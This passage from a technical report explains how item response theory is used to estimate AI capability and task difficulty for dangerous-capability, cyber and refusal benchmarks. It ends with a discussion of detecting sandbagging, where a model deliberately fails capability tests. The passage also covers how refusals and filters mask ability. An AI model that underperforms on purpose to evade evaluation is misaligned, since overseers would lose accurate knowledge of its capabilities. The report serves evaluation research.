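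They found that most jumps reported in the literature on emergence were no larger than 50 percentage points, and that rises from chance to over 90% were very rare. Their two examples of such rises are GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse. In both cases the larger model had used at least roughly ten times as much compute as the smaller one. Averages over many tasks were even smoother. They cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the compute.

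Shah and colleagues conclude that very large jumps are rare, particularly between models trained with similar amounts of compute. This is compatible with the results above, because thresholds on different tasks can fall at different points and cancel out in an average, and the bend that Du and colleagues found would look gradual in a series of closely spaced models. Close spacing helps less when training runs split into two groups, because a series with one run per size could switch back and forth between the groups.

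Whether a jump of 50 points is small depends on the threat. Shah and colleagues regard moderate jumps as tolerable because the worst risks involve complex plans, which require reliable performance. But an attacker who can retry unnoticed doesn't need reliability. They also argue that a jump in one narrow skill does limited harm, because the model still can't complete the whole task without the other skills it lacks. That argument doesn't apply if the narrow skill is the last one missing, as in the earlier example of a 32-step attack with one hard step.

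Two of their caveats are important for dangerous capabilities. Researchers often find a smooth metric only after seeing a jump on the metric that matters, so the smooth metric's existence doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump. Most studies also vary the model but keep the scaffold fixed, so they miss jumps that better prompts or tools can cause, even in models already released.

### From small models to long attacks

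None of these experiments tested an agent on a long task. The largest model that Du and colleagues trained had 32 billion parameters, and the other models trained for these studies were far smaller. Some of the explanations are also likely to apply less well than others to such agents. An agent at a command line doesn't choose from a list of options, so a distractor can't draw it away from the right one, and Wu and Lo acknowledge that tests with open answers would need a different continuous score.

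The random split between runs seems more likely to carry over, because a long attack can depend on a single skill that one training run acquires and another does not. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, larger models usually succeeded more consistently, so the split may matter only for skills near the limit of what a model can learn, but those are the skills that matter for onset. If runs do split on these skills, one model's failure on a test is weak evidence that a model from the next training run will also fail, even at the same size and with the same data.

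Developers can't practically repeat the full training of a frontier model to find out, but they could reset the final layers of a smaller agent many times, retrain it each time, and compare the runs step by step on a simulated attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends some easier checks before anyone calls an ability emergent, including separating the tasks by difficulty, varying the prompts, removing the worked examples, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Separating tasks by difficulty is the most practical check for attack simulations, because testers can already record the step at which each attempt stopped.

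## How item response models estimate ability and difficulty

Testers have to estimate the difficulty of tasks before they can sort them by it. The share of models that pass a task is a poor measure of its difficulty because it depends on which models the testers tried. A model's pass rate similarly depends on which tasks they chose. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical formulas, developed for human tests, that give the chance of a pass from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Testers fit these formulas to the response matrix to estimate ability and difficulty together.

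### The Rasch model

The simplest formula is the Rasch model, or one-parameter logistic (1PL) model. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

The chance of a pass depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and is 50% when they are equal. An equivalent form is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of passing, so the unit of the scale is the logit. If one model is a logit more able than another, its odds of passing are about 2.7 times as high on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* shows that the item's difficulty cancels out of this comparison, so if the formula is true, any set of items should give the same difference in ability between the two models.

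The table applies the formula to an easy and a hard task.

| Ability of the model | Pass rate, difficulty 1 | Pass rate, difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 98% | 73% |

Suppose each generation of models gains one logit of ability. On the hard task, the first gain raises the pass rate by 3 percentage points and the fourth raises it by 23, so a steady rise in ability looks like a slow start followed by a jump. Testers who gave each model ten attempts at the hard task would see no passes 83% of the time at ability 0 and 62% of the time at ability 1. The early gain is clearer on the easy task, where the pass rate nearly doubles. By ability 4, the easy task's pass rate has little room left to rise, so the hard task is more useful for measuring further gains.

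The zero point of the scale is arbitrary because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the pass rates unchanged (Truong and Koyejo, *AI Measurement Science*, 2025). Analysts often set zero at the average ability of the models they have tested. Each new model then shifts the zero, so tracking ability over several years requires a fixed reference, such as one old model.

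### Discrimination and guessing

In the Rasch model, every item's curve has the same shape. The two-parameter logistic (2PL) model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the pass rate rises around the difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With a = 1, this is the Rasch formula. With a = 3, the pass rate on a task of difficulty 4 rises from 5% at ability 3 to 95% at ability 5, compared with 27% to 73% when a = 1. Onset on such a task is abrupt even if ability rises steadily. Very low discrimination is often a sign of a defective item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys.

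Neither formula allows for lucky guesses. The three-parameter logistic (3PL) model adds a floor c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

On a question with four options, the guessing parameter c is about 0.25. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty then answers correctly 62.5% of the time, and a model far below it still does so about a quarter of the time. For a capture-the-flag challenge, c is close to zero because the flag is practically impossible to guess.

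### What the formulas assume

All three formulas assume that a single trait accounts for the differences between models. If some models are strong at cryptography and weak at network attacks, and others are the reverse, no single number can describe both groups.

Item response models also assume local independence, which means that among AI models of equal ability, passing one item doesn't change the probability of passing another. Results on two items may be strongly correlated across a mixed group of models, because the more able models tend to pass both. As Partchev (2004) explains in *A visual guide to item response theory*, this correlation should vanish once ability is held fixed. Items that share a text passage or a prompt template can break this assumption. The 32 steps of The Last Ones do break it, because a model that gets stuck at step 19 never attempts the 13 steps after it. Recording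 those steps as failures would count one obstacle 14 times.

The curves must also be monotone, meaning that more ability never lowers the chance of a pass. Wu and Lo found U-shaped results on hard multiple-choice questions, which violate this requirement.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* reports that the Rasch and 2PL models describe AI benchmark data well, although they were built for human tests. Truong and Koyejo hid random entries of response matrices and predicted them with a version that allows several traits. Given one hidden pass and one hidden failure, this version typically assigned the pass a higher probability 92% to 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the results follow regular patterns, but predicting randomly hidden entries is easier than predicting results for a new AI model or a new kind of task.

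### Estimating one model's ability

Suppose earlier work has established the difficulties of five Rasch items as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a new model passes three of them. The likelihood of an ability θ is the probability that a model with that ability would produce exactly this record. Because of local independence, it is a product with one factor per item:

L(θ) = Π Pⱼ^uⱼ × (1 − Pⱼ)^(1 − uⱼ),

where uⱼ is 1 if the model passed item j and 0 if it failed. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability that makes L as large as possible. In the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number.

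At θ = 0, the five pass rates are 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12%, which add up to 2.5 expected passes. At θ = 1 they add up to 3.3. The estimate must therefore lie between 0 and 1, and a standard method for finding it, Newton–Raphson, repeats the step

new θ = old θ + (observed passes − expected passes) / I(θ),

where I(θ) is the test information, the sum of P(1 − P) over the items. At θ = 0 the information is 0.853, so the first step gives 0.5 / 0.853, or 0.586. Further steps settle at about 0.59.

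Information also determines the precision of the estimate. Its standard error is

SE = 1 / √I(θ).

At the ability estimate of 0.59, the information is 0.83 and the standard error is about 1.1, so a 95% range for the ability runs from roughly −1.6 to 2.7. This model's predicted pass rate on a task of difficulty 4 is 3%, but rates from 0.4% to 22% are compatible with the result, so five items are too few for a useful warning.

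A Rasch item gives the most information, 0.25, when the model has an even chance of passing it. In the 2PL model, the information is a²P(1 − P), which peaks at a²/4. Guessing reduces the information because a pass might be luck. With c = 0.25 and a = 1, an item whose difficulty matches the model's ability gives 0.15.

Ability estimates are much less precise when the tasks are far too hard for the model. For a model of ability 0, 40 tasks of difficulty 0 give a standard error of 0.32, while 40 tasks of difficulty 4 give about 1.2, slightly worse than the 1.1 from the five tasks in the example. A test made up only of the most dangerous tasks is therefore a very inefficient way to measure models that can't yet do them.

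### When a model fails every item

If a model fails every item, a lower ability always fits the results better, so the likelihood has no maximum and the ability estimate goes to minus infinity. A perfect score gives an estimate of plus infinity. Such scores are rare on school tests. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, analyses a 31-question mathematics test and finds one zero and two perfect scores among 1,500 students. But in dangerous capability testing, a score of zero may be the usual result for years.

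The data still give an upper limit on ability. If a model fails all ten tasks of difficulty 4, its pass rate on such tasks is probably below 26%, by the formula for repeated failures given earlier. In the Rasch model, that corresponds to an ability below about 3.

Bayesian methods give a finite estimate by adding a prior, a distribution that describes which abilities are plausible before the test. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior distribution. Analysts report either its peak (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate) or its mean (the expected a posteriori, or EAP, estimate). With a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the MAP estimate is 0.27 instead of 0.59 for three passes out of five, and −1.38 instead of minus infinity for no passes.

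This pull towards the prior's mean is called shrinkage, and it can mislead when the data are weak. With the same prior, ten failures at difficulty 4 give a MAP estimate of −0.15 and a predicted pass rate of 1.5%. If the prior's mean is 3, perhaps because the model's predecessor was at that level, the same ten failures give an estimate of 1.9 and a pass rate of 11%. Shrinkage towards the average of past models also tends to make estimates too low for the most capable new models, which are the ones that matter for onset. Anyone reporting such an estimate should show how it changes under a less reassuring prior.

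### When the pass rate is enough

In the Rasch model, the probability of a complete record simplifies to

exp(θS − Σ uⱼbⱼ) / Π(1 + exp(θ − bⱼ)),

where S is the number of passes. Ability and the individual results meet only in the term θS. Once S is known, it makes no difference to the estimate which items the model passed. Statisticians say that the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability.

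In the example with five items, a model that passes the three hardest and fails the two easiest also gets an estimate of 0.59. Its record is about 400 times less probable than passing only the three easiest, but this ratio is the same at every ability, so both records give the same estimate. The odd record is a reason to doubt the data or the formula. For example, the model may have memorised some answers.

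If every model has taken every item, ranking by Rasch ability gives the same order as ranking by pass rate. The 2PL model can change the order because its sufficient statistic is a weighted total in which each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. Briggs gives an example with two items, one with a = 1 and b = 0, the other with a = 2 and b = 2. Someone who passes only the first gets an estimate of 1.05. Someone who passes only the second has the same raw score but an estimate of about 2.1.

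Stanford AIMS Lab concludes from sufficiency that anyone who reports an average score as the main result is implicitly assuming the Rasch model. They can test this assumption by checking whether the items behave as the model requires. For instance, success on each item should correlate positively with success on the rest of the test. Researchers applied such checks to nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty.

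Even when the Rasch model ranks AI models in the same order as their pass rates, it adds a standard error that depends on how closely the items' difficulty matches the AI model's ability. It also puts AI models and tasks on one scale, so a developer can say that an AI model is one logit short of an even chance of succeeding at a particular attack.

The advantage over raw pass rates is clearest when AI models have taken different items. Suppose one model passes 7 of 10 tasks of difficulty −1, and another passes 3 of 10 tasks of difficulty 2. The second model has a lower pass rate (30% against 70%) but a higher estimated ability (1.15 against −0.15). Missing results don't bias the estimates if testers chose the tasks in advance or based on results they recorded. They do cause bias if, for example, testers delete attempts that crashed and weak models crash more often. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore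 recommends that analysts model the reasons for missing results when the gaps are systematic.

### Choosing the next task

Since information depends on the match between task and model, testers can save effort by choosing tasks as they go. In computerized adaptive testing, they start with a provisional ability estimate, run the unused item with the most information at that ability, update the estimate, and repeat until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out. Truong and Koyejo mention 0.3 as a possible target for the standard error. Reaching it takes 45 perfectly matched Rasch items, or 12 if the items have a discrimination of 2.

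Hofmann and colleagues tried this on language models during training. They fitted a separate 2PL model to each of six benchmarks using the results of 102 other models, then estimated the ability of 61 to 94 saved copies of each of six models. On MMLU, the adaptive method gave more valid and less erratic results than a random sample with fifty times as many questions. They measured validity by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability.

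They also compared their method with other ways of shortening tests. It halved the average error in predicted rank, from 20.0 places to 10.1, compared with a method that used ten questions per benchmark. Compared with one that used 143, it had almost the same error (8.7 and 8.6) but much smoother training curves. Scoring by ability improved the method's validity, and adaptive selection reduced the noise. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety benchmarks.

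Adaptive selection would rarely give a weak model the hardest tasks, so the claim that it can't do them would be based only on the formula. This is a problem when the tasks measure dangerous capabilities. Testers who worry about a particular attack should probably test the model on it anyway, and use adaptive selection for the easier tasks that show how close the model is to succeeding.

### Partial credit and repeated attempts

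Some items have more than two outcomes. Partchev's example is a question about the area of a circle with a radius of 3 cm. One wrong option is naive, and another confuses area with circumference, which takes a little more knowledge. The partial credit model handles such items by giving each step up in score its own difficulty:

ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = θ − dₖ.

In Partchev's example, the steps are at about −1.5 and 2. As ability rises from −2 to 0, the predicted share of fully correct answers rises from 0.7% to 10%, and the share of intermediate answers rises from 37% to 74%. Pass/fail scoring would miss most of that change.

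An attack simulation could count as one item of this kind, with the furthest milestone reached as the score. This also avoids treating dependent steps as separate items. But ten attempts by each of a handful of models are too few to estimate 32 step difficulties, so testers would have to group the steps into a few milestones.

AI models can also attempt the same item many times without remembering earlier attempts, which people can't do. If a model passes k of n independent attempts, the binomial likelihood for that item is proportional to P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k), and the information is n times that of one attempt. In practice the gain is smaller, because repeated attempts mainly show how the model does on that particular task. Ten attempts at one task are therefore a weaker guide to general ability than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

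The binomial formula uses the number of passes. Counting a task as solved if any attempt passes would make onset appear too early. With ten independent attempts under this any-pass rule, a model has an even chance of solving a Rasch task of difficulty 4 at an ability of about 1.4, which is 2.6 logits below the ability needed for an even chance on a single attempt.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a beta distribution, which describes a quantity between 0 and 1. Its mean is the pass rate given by the Rasch or 2PL formula, and another parameter sets how closely the observed values cluster around that mean. The method can use success rates over many attempts or the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. In a simulation with 100 questions, it recovered Rasch difficulties almost perfectly from 2 models, while doing so with pass/fail data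 required at least 64.

This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The simulated probabilities had an error of only 0.01, and measuring a 50% success rate that precisely takes about 2,500 attempts. Two models would then need 5,000 attempts per question, compared with 64 for the pass/fail data. The saving applies to multiple-choice questions, where one run gives the probabilities directly, but not to long agent tasks. In their experiment with repeated attempts, Truong and colleagues also removed questions with extremely low success rates because these couldn't separate the models, but a study of onset would need to keep those questions.

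More encouragingly, they estimated ability from the easier half of each benchmark and predicted performance on the harder half, mostly with small errors. This supports using easy items in place of hard ones, although the hard items' difficulties were estimated from models that had already attempted them. The method found no trend on three benchmarks. On one of these, BoolQ, the difficulties had a standard deviation of only 0.19, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, where the method worked well. The information formula implies that a test whose items are similar in difficulty measures only a narrow range of abilities.

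### More than one trait

If one trait isn't enough, each model can have several. For two traits, the usual formula is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + z,

where a₁ and a₂ set how much the item draws on each trait and z sets how easy it is. Strength in one trait can make up for weakness in the other. With a₁ = a₂ = 1 and z = 0, a model with traits of 4 and −2 passes 88% of the time.

That is implausible for an attack that needs both skills. An alternative multiplies two Rasch probabilities, one for each skill. If both parts have difficulty 0, the same model then passes 12% of the time. This version suits attacks that fail if either skill is missing, and it allows a sudden onset when a model acquires the missing skill.

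Estimating more traits also requires more data. Even with data from 102 language models, Hofmann and colleagues got worse results from item response models with several traits than from those with one trait per benchmark.

### Estimating difficulty from few models

The worked example treated the item difficulties as known. In practice, analysts have to estimate them from the same table, and the number of models limits their precision. The standard error of a difficulty estimate is 1/√I, where I is now the sum of P(1 − P) over the models that tried the item. It is smallest when every model's ability is known and equals the item's difficulty. In a Rasch model with one attempt per model, that minimum is 0.71 logits for 8 models, the number of rows in the CyBench table described earlier, and 0.25 logits for 64 models.

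Several methods estimate abilities and difficulties together. Joint maximum likelihood treats them all as unknown numbers and searches for the best combination. Truong and Koyejo warn that this biases the difficulties on short tests, though the bias is small with more than about 100 items. Marginal maximum likelihood assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and averages over it. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values, and the computation required grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns, according to *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020). Variational inference is faster because it replaces the exact posterior with a simpler approximation. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) introduced the pseudo-Siamese estimator, which is based on neural networks.

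Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared the last four of these methods on simulated data. They took realistic abilities and item properties from six language model benchmarks, generated response matrices under three IRT formulas, and tested each method in 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or abilities did not follow a bell curve.

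Both conditions are common in AI testing. A typical set might contain many similar small models and three or four frontier ones, so their abilities would be far from normally distributed. Models from one family may also share training data and make the same mistakes, so they add less information than the same number of unrelated test-takers.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates difficulties from 12 AI models, then refits the IRT model 12 times, leaving out one AI model each time. The average correlations with the original difficulties are at least 0.97. But each refit uses 11 of the same 12 AI models. Even if all the passes and failures were random, an average over 12 results would correlate at about 0.96 with an average over 11 of them. The check shows that no single AI model dominates the estimates, but it provides little evidence about whether they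 are accurate.

With few models, a formula with few parameters is safer. Truong and colleagues used the Rasch form for their main results when they had data from only eight models. Another option is a hierarchical model, which treats the difficulties within a benchmark as draws from a common distribution, so that data on the other items improve the estimates for poorly measured ones. This works only if the items are similar.

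None of these methods can determine the difficulty of a task that every model has failed. Its maximum-likelihood difficulty is infinite, for the same reason that a model with no passes has an ability of minus infinity. If a model of known ability 3 fails such a task ten times, the difficulty is probably above 4, but it could be 5 or 15. To estimate the difficulty more precisely, testers need evidence from outside the table, such as how long the task takes a human expert.

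## Item response models applied to hazardous knowledge, cyber and refusal tests

Researchers have begun to fit item response models to tests related to danger. Only some of these tests measure capability, while others measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Onset depends on capability, since people can bypass or remove the safeguards that make a model refuse. Capability and compliance are hard to separate in practice because a model that refuses to answer a question on a capability test usually gets the same zero as one that doesn't know the answer.

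### Knowledge of biology and chemistry

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, which is a capability. They gave 12 commercial models 3,773 four-option questions, 1,938 in biology and 1,835 in chemistry. They used the three-parameter formula with the guessing floor fixed at 0.25 and the discrimination fixed at 1, so the questions differ only in difficulty.

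The table gives each model's ability in logits, with standard errors in brackets. Zero is the average of all the estimates. The last column gives a separate score from 0 to 100 for resisting harmful requests.

| Model | Release | Biology | Chemistry | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | −2.05 (0.10) | −4.09 (0.16) | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | −1.77 (0.10) | −0.45 (0.10) | 66.3 |
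| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.20 (0.13) | 0.82 (0.11) | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1.59 (0.14) | 1.21 (0.11) | 96.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −1.22 (0.09) | −1.20 (0.10) | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | −0.29 (0.10) | 0.56 (0.11) | 89.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.77 (0.12) | −0.11 (0.10) | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | −0.37 (0.10) | 1.11 (0.11) | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.24 (0.11) | 0.02 (0.10) | 60.2 |
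| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.37 (0.10) | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | August 2026 | 0.82 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.10) | 73.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.04 (0.12) | 0.83 (0.11) | 95.8 |

The average of biology and chemistry ability rises with every release in the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, but each ability does not always rise on its own. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, chemistry fell by 0.67 logits. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, chemistry rose by 1.22 logits, but biology fell by 1.14, over seven times the standard error of the difference.

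Some of the rise may not reflect steady progress in training. The families mix smaller and larger models, such as Haiku and Opus. The questions also come from public sources, including a Chinese university entrance exam, so newer models may have seen them in training.

Only 304 of the 3,773 questions deal specifically with hazards, and 265 of those are in chemistry. The rest cover background science. Accuracy on the 304 questions ranks the models in nearly the same order as accuracy on the whole set (a rank correlation of 0.93), but FUSE mainly measures the general science that an untrained attacker would lack. It also can't show an onset, because even GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 67% of the biology questions and 44% of the chemistry questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%.

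### Difficulty from pooled pass rates

Jin and colleagues didn't estimate difficulties and abilities together. They calculated each question's difficulty directly from p, the share of the 12 models that answered it correctly:

b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25)).

This is the response formula solved for b with the ability set to zero, as if p were the pass rate of a single average model. But the 12 models differ widely in ability, and averaging over them pulls the estimated difficulties towards the middle. Suppose half the models have an ability of −2 and half an ability of 2. On a question with a true difficulty of 2, their pass rates are 26% and 62.5%. The average is 44%, for which the formula gives a difficulty of only 1.05.

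The hardest questions are a bigger problem because the formula is undefined when p is 25% or less. Jin and colleagues raised p to 25.1% in those cases, so every question that three or fewer of the 12 models answered correctly gets the same difficulty, 6.6, while a question that four answered correctly gets 2.1. A minimum of 26% would have given the hardest questions a difficulty of 4.3, so the 6.6 reflects the choice of minimum rather than the data.

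At a difficulty of 6.6, a correct answer counts almost entirely as luck, even for the best model. That is reasonable for a single question, since if 12 models guessed, three would be right on average. But if the same three leading models were right on many questions this hard, they would probably have knowledge that the others lack, and their ability estimates would hardly reflect it. This weakness matters for measuring onset because new knowledge would show up first on the hardest questions.

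The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the distances between them. When Jin and colleagues recalculated the difficulties leaving out one model at a time, the order barely changed (rank correlations of 0.99 in biology and 1.00 in chemistry). The standard errors in the table leave out uncertainty in the difficulties. Jin and colleagues calculate that having only 12 models typically adds just 0.03 to 0.04 logits of uncertainty, but this excludes the bias from the formula.

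They also acknowledge that abilities estimated from different versions of the question bank are not directly comparable, because question difficulties are estimated separately for each version. They plan to keep some questions in every version to link the scales, but have tried this only on synthetic data. The 12 models in the table can be compared with each other because they all took the same questions, but testers couldn't simply add a model that took a new version next year.

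### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

The resistance score in FUSE measures a model's willingness to give harmful help. An automated attacker pressed each model for such help in 298 scenarios of five rounds each, and an AI judge graded the replies. On a sample of 50, the judge's scores were on average 23.8 points higher than those of three human experts, so Jin and colleagues use them only to rank the models.

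Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same average knowledge (0.01 logits apart), but their resistance scores differ by 30 points. Much of this gap may come from a filter outside the model. Opus 4 returned an empty reply in 68% of rounds. Jin and colleagues attribute these empty replies to filtering by the provider and count them as successful refusals. In the 76 scenarios where Opus 4 replied every time, it scored 69.4, only 9 points above DeepSeek-V3.

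Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro make a better comparison because both rarely returned empty replies. Kimi K3 is 0.3 logits more knowledgeable on average and scores 22 points higher on resistance, so more knowledge does not always mean less refusal. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between knowledge and resistance is 0.56, but the 95% interval (0.02 to 0.88) is too wide to show how closely the two are usually related.

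In the knowledge test, an empty reply counts as a wrong answer, so a filter can make a model look both safer and less knowledgeable. Opus 4.5 answered 84.7% of the biology questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 78.4%. A filter that blocked about 7% of the questions would be enough to produce that drop, though Opus 4.8 may also know less biology.

Refusals lower the ability estimates of strong models most. Suppose all questions have a difficulty of 0, guessing never works, and models refuse a fifth of the questions at random. A model that would have passed 50% now passes 40% and its estimate falls by 0.4 logits, while one that would have passed 95% now passes 76% and loses 1.8 logits. However much a model knows, its estimate can't exceed 1.4. A series of increasingly able models would therefore seem to level off, and if someone found a way around the refusals, their estimates would jump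 even though their knowledge had not changed.

Testers can limit this problem by recording refusals separately and estimating ability twice, once counting refusals as failures and once counting them as passes. The ability the model would have shown without refusing lies between the two estimates. Developers can also test a version of the model without filters or refusal training, but outside testers who can use only the public service can't.

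### Finding and repairing software flaws

In cybersecurity, the main applications so far measure defensive capability. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 250 tasks that required finding and repairing security flaws the testers had inserted into real open-source programs. The agents did not know the kind of flaw, its location, or how many places it affected. A repair passed if it blocked the attack and the program still worked. Attackers also have to find flaws, but the benchmark does not test attacking.

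Each agent tried every task four times, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the number of passes. Because no results are missing, the model ranks the agents in the same order as their pass rates, but it also estimates how hard the tasks are relative to the agents' abilities. The strongest agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67% of its attempts. Sixty-six tasks have an estimated difficulty above its ability, so its predicted pass rate on each is below 50%. Refitting the model to resampled results gave a 95% range of 48 to 78 for the number of such tasks.

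On the task of median difficulty, the predicted pass rate is 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. In logits, the top group is about 0.8 above the middle group and 1.5 above the lowest.

All 11 agents failed every attempt at 20 of the tasks. The strongest agent tried each of these tasks only four times, and four failures are compatible with a pass rate of 50%. Combining all 44 failures on a task would put its pass rate below about 7%, but only if the agents were equally able and their attempts independent. The claim that these tasks are beyond the strongest agent therefore depends largely on the failures of weaker agents, and on the assumption that one trait explains the results of all 11.

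This assumption seems to hold only roughly. Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. Some of these differences are due to chance, because four attempts are few. The leading agent also changes from one type of flaw to another, but that could be chance too, since there are only 17 to 40 tasks per type and the top four agents are within three points of each other.

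Astra's results were more consistent than Opus 5.5's, which is harder to explain. Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks and had mixed results on 44, while Opus 5.5 passed all four on 132 and had mixed results on 66. In a Rasch model, two agents of similar ability should have similar numbers of mixed results. The fitted curves may therefore overstate how much Astra would gain from further attempts, which matters when an attacker can retry freely.

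Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also count an attempt as a failure when the model's provider blocks the request, for example because of a safety filter. The ability estimates therefore apply to the agent as users encounter it, and may understate the underlying model's ability.

In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a two-parameter model to decide which repair tasks to create. After each round of testing, their system compares how many agents are near each ability level with how much information the existing tasks give there. Where the tasks give too little, it selects or builds new ones of matching difficulty. It needed up to 29.5% fewer tasks than simpler methods to give comparable ability estimates. The best of the nine models they tested had a success rate of 28% on the 353 tasks.

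SecProbe adds tasks at the ability levels where current agents are concentrated, which is efficient for comparing them. To detect the onset of dangerous capabilities, testers would do better to add tasks in the range just below a danger threshold, so that suitable tasks exist before models reach that range.

### Refusal benchmarks and what else they measure

The studies with the most models mainly concern willingness. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* covers six safety benchmarks. On one of them, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities range from 1.2 to 6.1.

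Much of this spread comes from the logit scale. If all the items were equally difficult, a rise from 95.7% to 99.9% safe responses would be 3.8 logits, but only 42 fewer unsafe responses per 1,000. The estimate for the safer model would also depend on a single unsafe response. The scale also stretches small differences near zero on capability tests, where a rise from 0.1% to 4.3% is again 3.8 logits.

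The six benchmarks also include the biology part of WMDP, where a correct answer counts as unsafe. A high "safety ability" on these questions means that a model either lacks the knowledge to answer them or withholds the answers. Seventy-eight adaptively chosen questions out of 1,273 were enough to rank models almost as the full set did (an average correlation of 0.90), but the shorter test doesn't distinguish between these two explanations either.

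*BenchMIRT*, published by the American research institute Ai2 in September 2026, fitted a model with several traits to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main traits, which the researchers interpreted as safety and general reasoning. WMDP scores followed reasoning more closely than safety, and models that reasoned better scored worse because correct answers lower the score. Scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, also depended mainly on reasoning, because some of its questions require a model to keep track of who did what.

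An average of "safety" benchmarks can thus rise or fall because models have become more capable, even if their willingness to do harm has not changed. WMDP's link with general reasoning also suggests that hazardous knowledge mostly grows with general capability. But the newest models in the analysis date from March 2025, so the pattern may have changed since.

A single benchmark can also mix several traits. HarmBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but Ai2 found that the benchmark's questions about copyrighted text had much less to do with safety than the others. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also reports that a single factor does not fit HarmBench.

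*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers at AISI, is the largest study of this kind. It uses responses from 192 models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks. The benchmarks measure refusal of harmful requests, willingness to answer harmless ones, and truthfulness, so the results provide little evidence about what the models are capable of.

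They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark and then looked for common factors behind the eight abilities, using the 134 AI models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation between AI models, two explained 69%, and three 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors over three, but all ruled out a single factor.

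Models that did well on SORRY-Bench, which gives higher scores for refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging the two scores would therefore hide most of the difference between strict and permissive models.

About ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. However, by 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

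The short tests also depend on good item estimates, which require data from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and estimated the items separately in each. On AdvBench, another refusal test, the 25 questions with the highest discriminations in one half kept an average of 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding priors that discouraged extreme values raised the figure to 68%. If discriminations are this unstable with dozens of models, estimates from the 11 or 12 models in CWE-bench and FUSE would be close to useless, which supports the use of one-parameter item response models in both.

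### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The effect on its ability estimate is the same as that of refusing, but there is no visible refusal for testers to count. A person-fit statistic offers a partial check. It measures how plausible a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a common version,

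l_z = (ln L − M) / S,

where L is the likelihood of the actual record at the estimated ability, and M and S are the mean and standard deviation of ln L over all the records that a model of that ability could produce.

In the earlier example with five Rasch items, a model that passed the three easiest and one that passed the three hardest both had an estimated ability of 0.59, but their l_z values are 1.0 and −4.4. The second model's low value is suspicious because a model that can do the hard tasks should rarely fail the easy ones.

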